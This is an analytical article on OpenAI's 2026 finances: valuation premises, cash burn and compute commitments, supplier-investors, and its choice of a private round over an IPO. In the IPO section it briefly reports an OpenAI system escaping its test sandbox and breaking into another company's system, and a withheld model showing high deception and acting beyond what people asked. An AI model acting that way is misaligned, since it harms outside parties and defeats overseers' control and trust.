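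Anthropic's results are the best evidence that an AI developer can make money. It had a small operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. These results are much better than OpenAI's but still far below 34%. Jonathan Tower of the venture firm Catapult told Forlini that investors were "confusing the magnitude of the AI opportunity with the profitability of its participants".

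Some believers in AI think OpenAI has a small chance of enormous success, which could also justify the price. The $3 trillion is an average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a 10% chance that OpenAI becomes worth $15 trillion would supply half of it. The same reasoning works against the price if failure is likely. If there is an even chance that OpenAI ends up worth only $500 billion, it would have to be worth about $5.5 trillion in the other case, with yearly profits of about $220 billion. Nobody can check such probabilities against quarterly results.

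### Premise 5: investors came to OpenAI

Large investors reportedly started the September talks. When buyers make the first approach, a seller can reasonably think it should ask for a higher price.

But their proposal was for $1.2 trillion, so it is evidence for that price and at most a reason to try a higher one. The early reports also gave no amount of money. An offer to invest $1 billion at that valuation would show far less demand than an offer to invest $30 billion.

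The investors who approach a company first are likely to be the most enthusiastic. A company that wants a few billion dollars can sell to them alone, but to raise $30 billion it also has to persuade more cautious investors, at a price acceptable to the least enthusiastic investor it needs. This would explain why OpenAI found willing buyers at about $1.2 trillion and then couldn't fill even a reduced round at almost the same price.

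The proposal also came before investors knew OpenAI's revenue. The public figure in August was $40 billion, which made $1.2 trillion look like 30 times revenue. OpenAI's documents later showed revenue of about $30 billion at the end of July, which put the multiple at about 40. By September, revenue had grown enough to bring the multiple down.

In OpenAI's favor, the first investors paid $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, slightly more than the original proposal, a month after they learned about the lower revenue, so the September interest was genuine. OpenAI was also selling at a bad time, with AI stocks falling and Anthropic about to list. But investors still put plenty of money into AI companies in November, and most of it went to Anthropic. According to Pejic, Anthropic raised $107 billion that month from its IPO and a private placement, nearly ten times what OpenAI's first investors had paid.

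Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved quickly. Neither their opinion nor September's proposal is binding, but if early talk counts as evidence for the $1.5 trillion price, their opinion must count against it.

### How much of the price depends on growth

The argument relies most on the second premise. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion a year but its profit margin rose to match Microsoft's, it would earn $18 billion a year. At 25 times profit, it would be worth $450 billion. The remaining $1.05 trillion, or 70% of the proposed valuation, depends on future growth.

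The third and fourth premises depend on the same growth. Investors pay 22 or 32 times revenue for Anthropic because they expect its revenue to be much larger in a few years, and would have no reason to pay a similar multiple for a company whose revenue had stopped rising. Slower growth would also make the required profit harder to reach. If OpenAI's 2030 revenue is half its forecast, a $120 billion profit would be 69% of that revenue, a higher share than under any assumption in the table.

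OpenAI had expected to grow by about 25% in the two months when it stayed flat. Two months are too few to disprove a forecast that runs to 2030, but the shortfall matters because investors were being asked to pay mostly for growth.

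## What the money is for and how long it lasts

If OpenAI's revenue grows more slowly than planned, investors will have to cover more of its costs. Its largest cost is renting data centers full of chips to train new models and run existing ones for customers. In February it planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. It now expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, so the planned training would use up nearly all of it, leaving little to pay for serving customers.

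*OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also developing a custom AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device. The device could ship in spring 2027, but in February OpenAI expected only $1.5 billion of revenue that year from hardware and other new products.

Deutscher notes that the money from the autumn round should help pay for infrastructure until the IPO. If OpenAI also spends some of it on acquisitions, its cash will run out sooner than its forecasts imply, because those forecasts are for free cash flow, which normally excludes acquisitions.

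### Losses, cash burn and commitments

OpenAI's operating loss, the amount by which its running costs exceeded its revenue, was $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That included $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which uses no cash, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI showed investors a loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes that pay.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, a figure that counts only money coming in and going out. It had made more than $665 billion in spending commitments, which are promises to pay for things a company hasn't received yet.

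Adding these figures together counts the same money more than once. If OpenAI pays Microsoft $1 billion for a quarter's computing under a long-term contract, the payment adds $1 billion to both its operating loss and its cash burn, and reduces its remaining commitments by $1 billion.

Losses and cash burn can also differ widely. In 2025 OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion but burned only about $8 billion. Zitron (2026), who had seen the audited accounts, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that its net loss was even larger, at $38.5 billion. Gadget Review's *OpenAI's $34 Billion Burn* explains that the net loss included a $41.55 billion non-cash charge from the company's restructuring. A company can even gain cash while making an operating loss. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, yet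 杨 reports that it took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent.

OpenAI has repeatedly underestimated its cash burn for 2026. It forecast $8 billion in early 2025, $17 billion that autumn and $25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) gives the latest forecast. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the forecast implies an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three, a pace of $55 billion a year.

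OpenAI forecasts a cash burn of $40 billion for 2027, down from the $57 billion it expected in February. The forecast is lower because OpenAI now expects revenue of about $105 billion, up from about $62 billion. Its expected total spending, roughly revenue plus cash burn, has risen from $119 billion to $145 billion.

### What OpenAI has promised to pay

The $665 billion figure is as of March 31, 2026, although Deutscher dates The Information's report of it to July. It mostly covers long-term contracts to rent chips and data centers. OpenAI had no debt on March 31 and had spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*.

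OpenAI can have such large plans and no debt because its partners do much of the borrowing and building. By November 2025, the partners had taken on or were negotiating $96 billion of debt, according to a Financial Times count in Fortune (2025). OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn through 2030 fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even though its expected spending on computing had risen since February. Stan also attributes this drop to partners doing much of the borrowing and building.

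Several other totals have been published. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) gives a total for the signed contracts AIStockWire could find, and *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives a total to 2030.

| Figure | What it counts | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| $665 billion | Purchase commitments, mostly for computing | March 31, 2026 |
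| $730 billion | Signed computing contracts at full value, including maximum amounts | November 2026 |
| $750 billion | Computing commitments | Through 2030 |
| $856 billion | Expected spending on computing and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 |
| $665 billion | Expected cost of training and running models | Through 2030, as forecast in February 2026 |

The Information reported $665 billion once for contracts and once for a forecast, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

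The largest contract is with Oracle, for $300 billion over five years, or an average of $60 billion a year, according to TechSpot. In October it was still due to start in 2027, according to an update to IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025), so it runs past 2030. OpenAI has also promised Microsoft $250 billion, but didn't say over how many years when it announced the deal.

Outsiders can't calculate how much of its contracts OpenAI could cancel, because it has published no IPO papers and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are not public. Anthropic's IPO papers give its cancellation terms, and AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's $672 billion of contracts as non-cancelable.

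Postponement may be easier. Computing contracts are often "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for reserved chips once the supplier delivers them, even if the chips go unused (Sean, 2026, *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment*). If OpenAI's contracts work this way, a late data center would delay its bills but weak sales would not.

OpenAI has also dropped plans before. In March 2026, it and Oracle abandoned an expansion of their Texas data center, and Meta began discussing taking the capacity (Adler 2026, *Oracle-OpenAI Data Center Deal Collapses as Meta Circles Stranded Capacity*). This is weak evidence about signed contracts, but it suggests that OpenAI might get out of one if another customer is waiting, because the supplier would have less reason to hold OpenAI to the deal. This works best when computing is scarce. A general fall in demand for AI would hurt OpenAI's sales and leave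 its suppliers with nobody else to sell to. In early December, The Information was already reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental prices.

Oracle said in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle raised that money itself, so "fully funded" means that Oracle can build the data centers, which OpenAI still has to pay to use.

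### How long $130 billion lasts

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Fortune that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, Forlini reported on December 4. A balance sheet lists everything a company owns, so the figure could include long-term investments, or money that investors had promised and not yet paid. A rough sum suggests that it is nearly all spendable. OpenAI ended 2025 with about $40 billion in cash, and since then:

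$40 billion + $122 billion (March round) + $11 billion (autumn round) − $45 billion (cash burn) = $128 billion

This assumes that the March investors have paid in full. Amazon and SoftBank have, and Nvidia's last $10 billion was due on October 1. 杨 also reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. That total excludes the Nvidia payment, SoftBank's last $10 billion and the $11 billion from the autumn round. Some of the $130 billion may be in bonds or similar securities, but OpenAI could sell those quickly.

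At $45 billion a year, $130 billion lasts 2.9 years. Another $30 billion, the amount OpenAI originally wanted to raise, would add eight months. The $9 billion it was still looking for in December would add about ten weeks.

OpenAI's burn is unlikely to stay at $45 billion, though. The table starts from the beginning of 2027 and tries other paths.

| Cash burn | $130 billion lasts | With $30 billion more |
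|---|---|---|
| $45 billion every year | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
| $55 billion every year (the average pace since April 2026) | 2.4 years | 2.9 years |
| $40 billion in 2027, then $64 billion a year | 2.4 years | 2.9 years |
| $57 billion in 2027, $85 billion in 2028, $51 billion in 2029 | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |

The path with $64 billion a year combines OpenAI's newest forecast for 2027 with its July forecast of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, and spreads the remainder evenly over 2028 to 2030. The path that peaks at $85 billion is OpenAI's February forecast, as The Decoder reported it. It is the only recent forecast with a figure for every year to 2030, when OpenAI expected to take in $39 billion more than it spent. But it is out of date, and its five-year total is $179 billion, $99 billion less than the July total.

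On these forecasts, the cash would run out between late 2028 and late 2029. All of them assume fast growth. If OpenAI's 2027 revenue is $50 billion instead of $105 billion and its spending doesn't change, it will burn $95 billion that year. At that rate, $130 billion would last 1.4 years, until about May 2028.

That is probably too pessimistic, because a company with fewer sales spends less on serving customers. In February OpenAI expected to keep at least 52 cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs. At that margin, losing $55 billion of revenue would add about $29 billion to the burn, for a total of $69 billion, and the cash would last 1.9 years.

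### Did OpenAI need the money?

OpenAI did not need the money soon. It plans to go public in 2027, and its cash should last beyond that year even if revenue stops growing and it doesn't cut spending.

OpenAI will need more money eventually. If it burns $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, it will burn about $233 billion of that after this year, roughly $100 billion more than it has. In November 2025 the bank HSBC calculated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has raised $133 billion since then, which leaves $74 billion. A $30 billion round would have covered less than half of either shortfall, so the IPO or borrowing will have to supply most of the rest.

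The other reading is that OpenAI raised money because the share price made selling attractive, whether or not it needed the cash. The company called the round "opportunistic", and in early November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out that the price was almost 50% higher than in March.

But a seller only taking advantage of a good price could have walked away when investors rejected $1.4 trillion, or stopped after the first $11 billion. OpenAI instead lowered the price, reduced the size of the round and then gave investors more time. It seems to have wanted the money more than the word "opportunistic" implies.

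OpenAI most likely wanted a bigger cash reserve before its bills rise in 2027. It had just burned far more than it forecast, so a few extra months of cash were worth having. Dina adds that OpenAI plans to borrow even though it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Lenders and suppliers will probably look closely at how much cash it holds.

### Suppliers that are also investors

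Some of OpenAI's largest investors are also its suppliers. When Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, OpenAI said it would buy 2 gigawatts of capacity, measured by electricity use, on Amazon's own AI chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI and rents computing power to it. About 72% of what OpenAI spends directly on serving customers goes to Microsoft and other related parties, The Next Web reports.

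Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI*, describes reported talks about Nvidia financing up to $350 billion of chip sales to the company. In separate talks, Nvidia was considering guarantees of up to $250 billion for a campus in Ohio, which SoftBank's energy business would build and OpenAI would lease.

Critics object that these suppliers are, as an article on Sahi puts it, "in part, funding their own future revenues." The table follows one dollar from Amazon, using an invented figure of 60 cents for what it costs Amazon to supply a dollar's worth of computing.

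| Step | Amazon's cash | OpenAI's cash | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys new OpenAI shares | −$1.00 | +$1.00 | Amazon owns $1 of shares |
| OpenAI pays Amazon for computing | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | Amazon reports $1 of revenue |
| Amazon runs the chips | −$0.60 | None | OpenAI trains or runs its models |
| Total | −$0.60 | None | |

Suppose Amazon invests a dollar in OpenAI, and OpenAI spends it on Amazon computing that costs 60 cents to provide. Amazon reports a dollar of revenue, although no outside customer has spent anything. It has also acquired a dollar's worth of shares for 60 cents, so it can afford a higher share price than an investor who sells OpenAI nothing. A valuation set by suppliers may therefore be too high. The discount is real only if OpenAI would otherwise have bought the computing elsewhere. If OpenAI would have rented from Amazon anyway, Amazon would have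 earned the 40-cent profit without investing.

The usual reply is that OpenAI uses the computing to serve people and businesses, who paid it $10 billion in the third quarter, and that this money doesn't come from Amazon or Nvidia. But it doesn't yet cover OpenAI's spending. With revenue of $35 billion and a cash burn of $45 billion, customers are covering about 44 cents of each dollar OpenAI spends in 2026, and investors are covering the rest. Under its plan for 2027, customers would cover 72 cents. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether OpenAI grows as forecast.

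Suppliers that invest also take a larger risk. If OpenAI can't pay its bills, they lose a customer and the value of their shares at the same time.

The autumn round depended much less on suppliers than the March round. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised all but $12 billion of the March round. In autumn, reporters did not name Amazon or Nvidia among those who had paid, and SoftBank was discussing only several hundred million dollars. Most of the first $11 billion must therefore have come from other investors, who paid nearly as much as the smaller investors had promised in March, at a share price almost 50% higher.

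The main difference from the March round was that the autumn round had no supplier, or investor like SoftBank, willing to invest tens of billions. The autumn price is a better guide than the March price to what ordinary investors think OpenAI is worth, although the Emirati investors may have had other motives.

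## Why OpenAI chose private money over an IPO in 2026

OpenAI spent the first half of 2026 preparing for an IPO that could have come as early as the fall. It then put off the listing and turned to private investors, who had paid it $11 billion by early December. Anthropic listed in November and raised $81 billion.

Altman said OpenAI was waiting because of AI safety. Less than three months earlier, The New York Times had reported a different reason, which was that Altman wouldn't list the company for less than $1 trillion. Both reasons can be true, but they suggest different things about when OpenAI will go public.

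### From a fall listing to a bridge round

Altman confirmed the delay in a September 11 interview with Fortune, published the next day. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", he said (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, described this as the first on-the-record confirmation that there would be no IPO in 2026, and expected one in "2027 or later". On September 29, Altman told CNBC that he had no IPO timeline (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). So 2027 is the earliest year for a listing, and OpenAI hasn't committed to it.

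The autumn round was meant to fund OpenAI until the IPO, and Bloomberg's sources had mentioned a delay of one or two quarters. At a cash burn of $45 billion a year, the roughly $11 billion the first investors paid would cover about another quarter, and the reduced $20 billion target would cover slightly less than two. OpenAI probably didn't choose these amounts to match the delay, since it first wanted $30 billion and already had enough cash to last beyond 2027.

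A bridge round also ties its investors to the IPO. Under US rules, people who buy shares privately generally have to hold them for six months to a year before selling them publicly. Banks also usually make existing shareholders wait about six months after an IPO. If OpenAI listed in mid-2027, someone who invested in November 2026 might not be able to sell until the end of 2027. These investors care about the share price at that point, which depends on how the IPO goes.

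### What public and private investors get to see

A private company can choose what it discloses and to whom, whereas a company listed in the United States has to make public what it tells its investors.

| | Listed company | Private round |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Audited accounts in a public prospectus | Whatever the company agrees to show selected investors |
| Risks | A public list of everything important that could go wrong | Private documents, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
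| Later reports | Traditionally every quarter, plus notices of certain major events within four business days | Whatever the investors' contracts require |
| False statements | IPO buyers can sue over the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them | Buyers usually have to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly |

Anthropic's prospectus contained its accounts and contract terms. It also included a warning that AI may pose existential risks to humanity, according to The Straits Times. Outsiders have no prospectus for OpenAI, so they had to work out its revenue from leaks, and for nine days in the autumn many were off by about $20 billion.

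Investors in the private round saw more than the public did but still complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque. They had some leverage to get more information, because they could refuse to invest. The public has no similar leverage to get the accounts and check whether OpenAI can pay for its data centers.

### Selling shares while the SEC reviews an IPO

US law requires a company to register a sale of shares with the SEC, which includes publishing a prospectus, unless the sale qualifies for an exemption. The main exemption covers private sales, and a company doesn't lose it by submitting a draft prospectus for confidential review. OpenAI could therefore prepare an IPO and sell shares privately at the same time, as long as it kept the two separate.

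To keep a private round separate from its IPO, a company must not find the private buyers through the IPO's publicity. The easiest way to show that it didn't is to point to an existing relationship with them. SoftBank and MGX plainly qualify because they already owned OpenAI shares. A company must make its prospectus public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the IPO to investors. Once the prospectus is public, separation is harder to show because almost anyone could have heard about the shares from the IPO. A bridge round is therefore easier to sell while the draft is still confidential.

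If OpenAI gives private buyers an important figure that the prospectus later omits or contradicts, IPO investors could sue. This gives its lawyers a reason to share less than private investors normally expect, and may partly explain the lack of transparency those investors complained about.

The SEC's Rule 506 sets out two ways to sell privately to individuals:

- Without advertising, a company can sell to any number of accredited investors and up to 35 others who understand finance well enough to judge the risks.
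- With advertising, it can sell only to accredited investors, and has to check that they qualify.

An individual usually counts as accredited if they earn more than $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million in assets besides their home. In November, OpenAI was reportedly working with banks to reach small investors as well as wealthy ones. Under these rules, most small investors couldn't buy the shares directly and could only invest through something that holds them, such as the exchange-traded funds that took part in March.

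A company that uses Rule 506 has to file a public notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the amount sold but not the valuation, so one from OpenAI would help settle whether investors had paid $11 billion or $15 billion. Companies can avoid filing it by relying on the broader exemption in the law itself.

If OpenAI keeps adding shareholders, it will eventually have to report like a public company even without an IPO. A company generally has to start publishing regular reports once 2,000 people, or 500 who aren't accredited investors, hold a class of its shares. Staff who received their shares as pay don't count. Facebook listed in 2012 partly because it was about to pass an older, lower limit. Altman was referring to these limits in December 2025 when he said OpenAI would "cross all of the shareholder limits and stuff at some point" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says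 he's '0%' excited to be CEO*).

### Altman's argument for waiting

Altman gave his reasons in the Fortune interview and in another with Bloomberg on September 29. Put together, they make this argument:

1. AI has reached a level that needs new safety measures.
2. Those measures may require decisions that cost the company money, such as withholding a model.
3. A newly listed company is under more pressure not to make such decisions.
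4. OpenAI should therefore wait before it lists.

He told Bloomberg that OpenAI wanted to make some of these decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". He defended the company's complicated structure to Fortune on similar grounds, saying OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

#### Has AI reached a new level?

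The evidence for this is good. During a test in the summer, an OpenAI system escaped from its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and broke into another company's system to get an answer. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In August OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks to strengthen its security. The break-in is poor advertising because it is embarrassing and had an outside victim, even though AI companies have an interest in making their models sound powerful.

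Most of these events came after the New York Times report in June, so they can't explain why OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027. They may well have made Altman more certain about it.

This argument for delaying an IPO has no obvious end date. Altman told Bloomberg that OpenAI was "adjusting" to a "new level" of capability, which sounds temporary, but he also told Fortune that "society needs to contend with these models at each level of capability". If every new level calls for another adjustment, and models keep improving, 2027 will be no better than 2026 for going public. Waiting helps only if OpenAI can use the time to learn to make these decisions routinely.

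#### What did it cost to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

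Altman played down this case, although it is the obvious example of a costly safety decision. According to 杨 in *Altman：GPT-6.1 Astra安全不达标，没有IPO时间线，OpenAI不受Muse的威胁*, he said that OpenAI often builds a model, finds that it falls short, improves it and then releases it, and that this case was routine. The model's replacement followed within seven weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the next models, is dated November 17, and the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model.

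New models reportedly lifted OpenAI's annualized revenue by about 20% in July. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done the same from October 1, it would have added $10 billion to annualized revenue of $50 billion, or about $1.3 billion in sales over seven weeks. This rough estimate of the lost sales is about 0.1% of a $1.25 trillion valuation. The true figure could be higher, since GPT-6.2 sold poorly and the withheld model might have done better, or close to zero, because customers may have waited.

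Shontell (2026), who conducted the Fortune interview, writes in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that Altman would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development. A long pause would wreck OpenAI's valuation, which rests mostly on growth. Altman is right that safety may require costly decisions, but withholding GPT-6.1 Astra cost the company little by comparison. OpenAI also kept pursuing sales, launching an AI agent called Dots and a $500 subscription the day after it confirmed that it was withholding the model.

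#### Would a listing add pressure?

This is the claim on which the argument depends, because the first two would be just as true of a listed company.

Altman was already worried about going public in June 2023, when he said there was a real chance OpenAI would someday have to make "a very strange decision" and that he didn't want public-market investors to sue him over it (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). OpenAI was then valued at nearly $30 billion, so he wasn't trying to explain away a disappointing trillion-dollar IPO.

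The fear of lawsuits has some basis in Delaware law. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation like OpenAI can sue if they think its directors have failed to balance profit against its other duties. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $25 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Once the company lists, $2 million worth is enough. An IPO would therefore let thousands of investors use a right that only a handful of very large shareholders can easily use now.

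They would probably lose, though, because courts rarely overrule well-informed directors who have no personal stake in a decision. The terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted for the 2025 restructuring also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. Shareholders also couldn't replace directors after a listing, because the Foundation would still appoint the board.

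Altman made this point in an interview with Vanity Fair, recorded on the same day as the Fortune interview. Vanity Fair's parent company has a content deal with OpenAI. He said that the nonprofit would still govern OpenAI after an IPO and that the company would tell prospective shareholders that the mission came first. About the possibility that the share price would fall because OpenAI missed its profit targets, he said, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*).

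The two positions are hard to reconcile, because if OpenAI could ignore a falling share price, it had no safety reason to avoid going public. They are more consistent if Altman meant that the company would resist the pressure but would prefer not to face it during a crisis. That preference is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying that OpenAI has to stay private to be safe.

Private investors also put pressure on the company. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, notes that they have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI over the years and are still waiting to cash out. SoftBank has a particular reason to be impatient. It took out a $40 billion bridge loan, due in March 2027, to pay for its OpenAI investments, and its shares fell by more than 12% the day after the June report of an IPO delay, according to the news site Quartz.

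OpenAI's employees are also waiting for an IPO, since they can sell their private shares only when the company allows it, while Anthropic's staff now own shares with a public price. The delay could lead some of OpenAI's best people to leave, including staff it needs for safety work.

A private company that needs money also depends on fewer investors. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while it was seeking $30 billion, even though any large investor who disliked the decision could have stayed out. This speaks well of the company, but it also suggests that investor pressure doesn't decide such questions, and the argument for waiting to go public rests on the assumption that it does.

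#### What about Anthropic?

Anthropic's leaders accepted most of the same reasoning. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, and promised outside evaluators permanent access inside the company. Altman endorsed the plan. Anthropic still went public two months later.

Its warning about existential risk may even protect it from shareholder lawsuits. Investors who buy shares after reading that the product could endanger humanity will find it hard to argue in court that the company was too cautious. OpenAI could publish a similar warning and add that it will withhold models when it has to.

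Defenders of OpenAI can fairly reply that Anthropic has been public for less than three weeks and hasn't yet had to make an expensive safety decision in front of its new shareholders. Anthropic has shown that a company can go public while warning about its own technology, but not that it can act on those warnings once it is listed.

### The same decision, listed and private

Two hypothetical versions of OpenAI are each worth $1.25 trillion, but one is publicly listed and the other is private. In late September, each finds that its next model deceives people, withholds it for seven weeks, and loses $1.3 billion in sales.

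No rule automatically requires a listed company to announce that it has withheld a model. But it can't mislead investors about its plans or tip off a few large shareholders before the rest, so its lawyers would probably advise a public announcement. A private company could tell only its board and a few investors. In OpenAI's case, the public found out through a leak, which The Wall Street Journal reported and OpenAI confirmed the same day.

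Shareholders in a listed OpenAI could sell within seconds, complain on television or go to court. Shareholders in the private company mostly can't sell, but the largest can call Altman directly and refuse to join the next round. Neither group can replace the directors. Listing would give small investors more say but might well reduce a sovereign wealth fund's influence.

The owners bear the $1.3 billion loss in both cases. The listed company's owners might see a much bigger loss on paper, because traders could take the decision as a sign that later models would also be late. If the shares fell 5%, the company's market value would drop by $62.5 billion, nearly fifty times the lost sales. The private company's shares have no daily price, so its owners may not notice the loss until the next funding round. If the new buyers haven't heard about the delay, they will pay too much and bear part of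 the loss.

So going public wouldn't change who makes the decision or how much it costs in sales. It would make the reaction faster, louder and possibly out of proportion. Altman's worry makes sense if OpenAI's executives would give in to such a reaction even though shareholders couldn't remove them. They might, because a low share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff. Altman himself has less to lose than most chief executives, as he holds no shares directly and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. (He told Vanity Fair that he regretted this, because people trusted him less for it.)

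If OpenAI stays private, people who own no shares in it lose a source of information. Regulators, customers and researchers read prospectuses, and OpenAI's would have to describe any incident serious enough to matter to investors. According to Fortune, Altman has said that AI companies should be more open about serious accidents, so it is awkward that his safety argument keeps OpenAI out of a system that would require some openness. However, securities law protects investors rather than the general public, so a filing might never mention a model that endangers strangers without affecting profits.

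### Was it really about the price?

According to Quartz's account of a June 25 New York Times report, OpenAI's advisers had offered Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 to list at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He told them he wouldn't consider any cut to the valuation. The Times report didn't present safety as the reason for the delay.

The advisers were worried about the market. SpaceX had gone public that month at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised more than $85 billion, but its shares had fallen 24% within a week, from a peak of $202 to $153. Technology shares in general were swinging widely. Ma adds that markets were still volatile in September, with the war in Iran pushing up oil prices. The advisers weren't sure that ordinary investors would buy OpenAI's shares at the price it wanted, which was 17% above its March valuation.

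Safety concerns are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Altman had worried about public shareholders since 2023, yet by June 2026 OpenAI was preparing to list within months. He seems to have been willing to go public despite this worry if the price was right.

Price can't fully explain the delay either, because it had become less of an obstacle by mid-September. Investors were then offering to buy shares at a $1.2 trillion valuation, well above the figure Altman had insisted on in June, but he still ruled out an IPO in 2026. Price could have remained a concern, since a private offer for a small stake doesn't guarantee that the stock market would pay as much, and by then OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

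In October 2025, Friar was already aiming for a 2027 IPO. This suggests that the fall of 2026 was an ambitious early date and that the "delay" returned OpenAI to its original plan. Altman said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited to run a public company, and his reluctance probably didn't help the chances of an IPO in 2026.

OpenAI also had a reason to wait that neither Altman nor the June report mentioned. A public prospectus in September would have shown its losses, and that its annualized revenue was well below the figure in the press. Garfinkle wonders whether "apocalyptic fears of the future" are easier to talk about than "concerns of the present", though she calls the fears "deeply valid".

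2027 was probably always the more realistic date for an IPO. Most likely, a weak market ended OpenAI's attempt to go public sooner, and the summer's accidents then gave it a second, sincere reason not to hurry. Altman had good reason to emphasize safety in public, because saying that investors wouldn't pay his price would have made that price harder to get.

OpenAI's actions over the next year will be a better test of Altman's explanation. If the company goes public as soon as investors will pay enough, while it is still trying to fix deceptive models, then price was the main reason it stayed private. His explanation will look much stronger if OpenAI turns down a good price because a model isn't safe.

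### Listing below the private price

Waiting is also risky, because the November sale set a price that an IPO now has to beat. Pejic thinks an IPO won't beat it. He points out that Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion when investors had expected $2 trillion, which gave the market a cautious reference point for every other AI company. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's. Interest rates have risen since June, and the political backlash against AI has grown. He argues that investors who can buy Anthropic will want OpenAI only at a steep discount. He expects a poor valuation to leave OpenAI short of cash and to damage the story it tells about itself.

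The fear about cash seems exaggerated. Suppose OpenAI wanted to raise $80 billion, about as much as Anthropic did. At a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have to sell 6.0% of the company. At $960 billion, the valuation implied by Anthropic's multiple at its IPO, it would have to sell 7.7%. Existing owners would give up another 1.7 percentage points, but OpenAI would still raise the $80 billion if enough people wanted the shares.

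At a $960 billion valuation, most investors would still be ahead. Those who bought in March would be up 13%, though the November buyers would be down 23%. Even if OpenAI had guaranteed to cover any loss on the November buyers' $11 billion with extra shares, that would cost the other owners only about $2.6 billion.

The damage to OpenAI's reputation could be even greater. Employees would see their shares marked down, customers and lenders would read that the company had lost value, and Altman would have to publicly accept a price he had refused in private. He could wait longer, but OpenAI spends so fast that it would eventually need to raise money from the stock market.

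OpenAI's revenue might also grow enough to justify its price. At Anthropic's IPO multiple, adjusted for differences in how the two companies count sales through partners, OpenAI would need about $52 billion in annual revenue to be worth $1.25 trillion. Its annualized revenue was already about $50 billion at the end of November. The comparison favors OpenAI, because Anthropic has also grown since then and loses far less money, but it shows that OpenAI could close the gap.

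Anthropic's shares have risen well above their IPO price. If investors valued OpenAI's revenue the way they valued Anthropic's in early December, OpenAI could list above $1.25 trillion, even after a modest discount for its losses. Pejic writes that a wild, sustained rally would have been a sign that the market could bear another, more speculative AI listing. Anthropic's rally has been strong, but on December 4 it was less than two weeks old.
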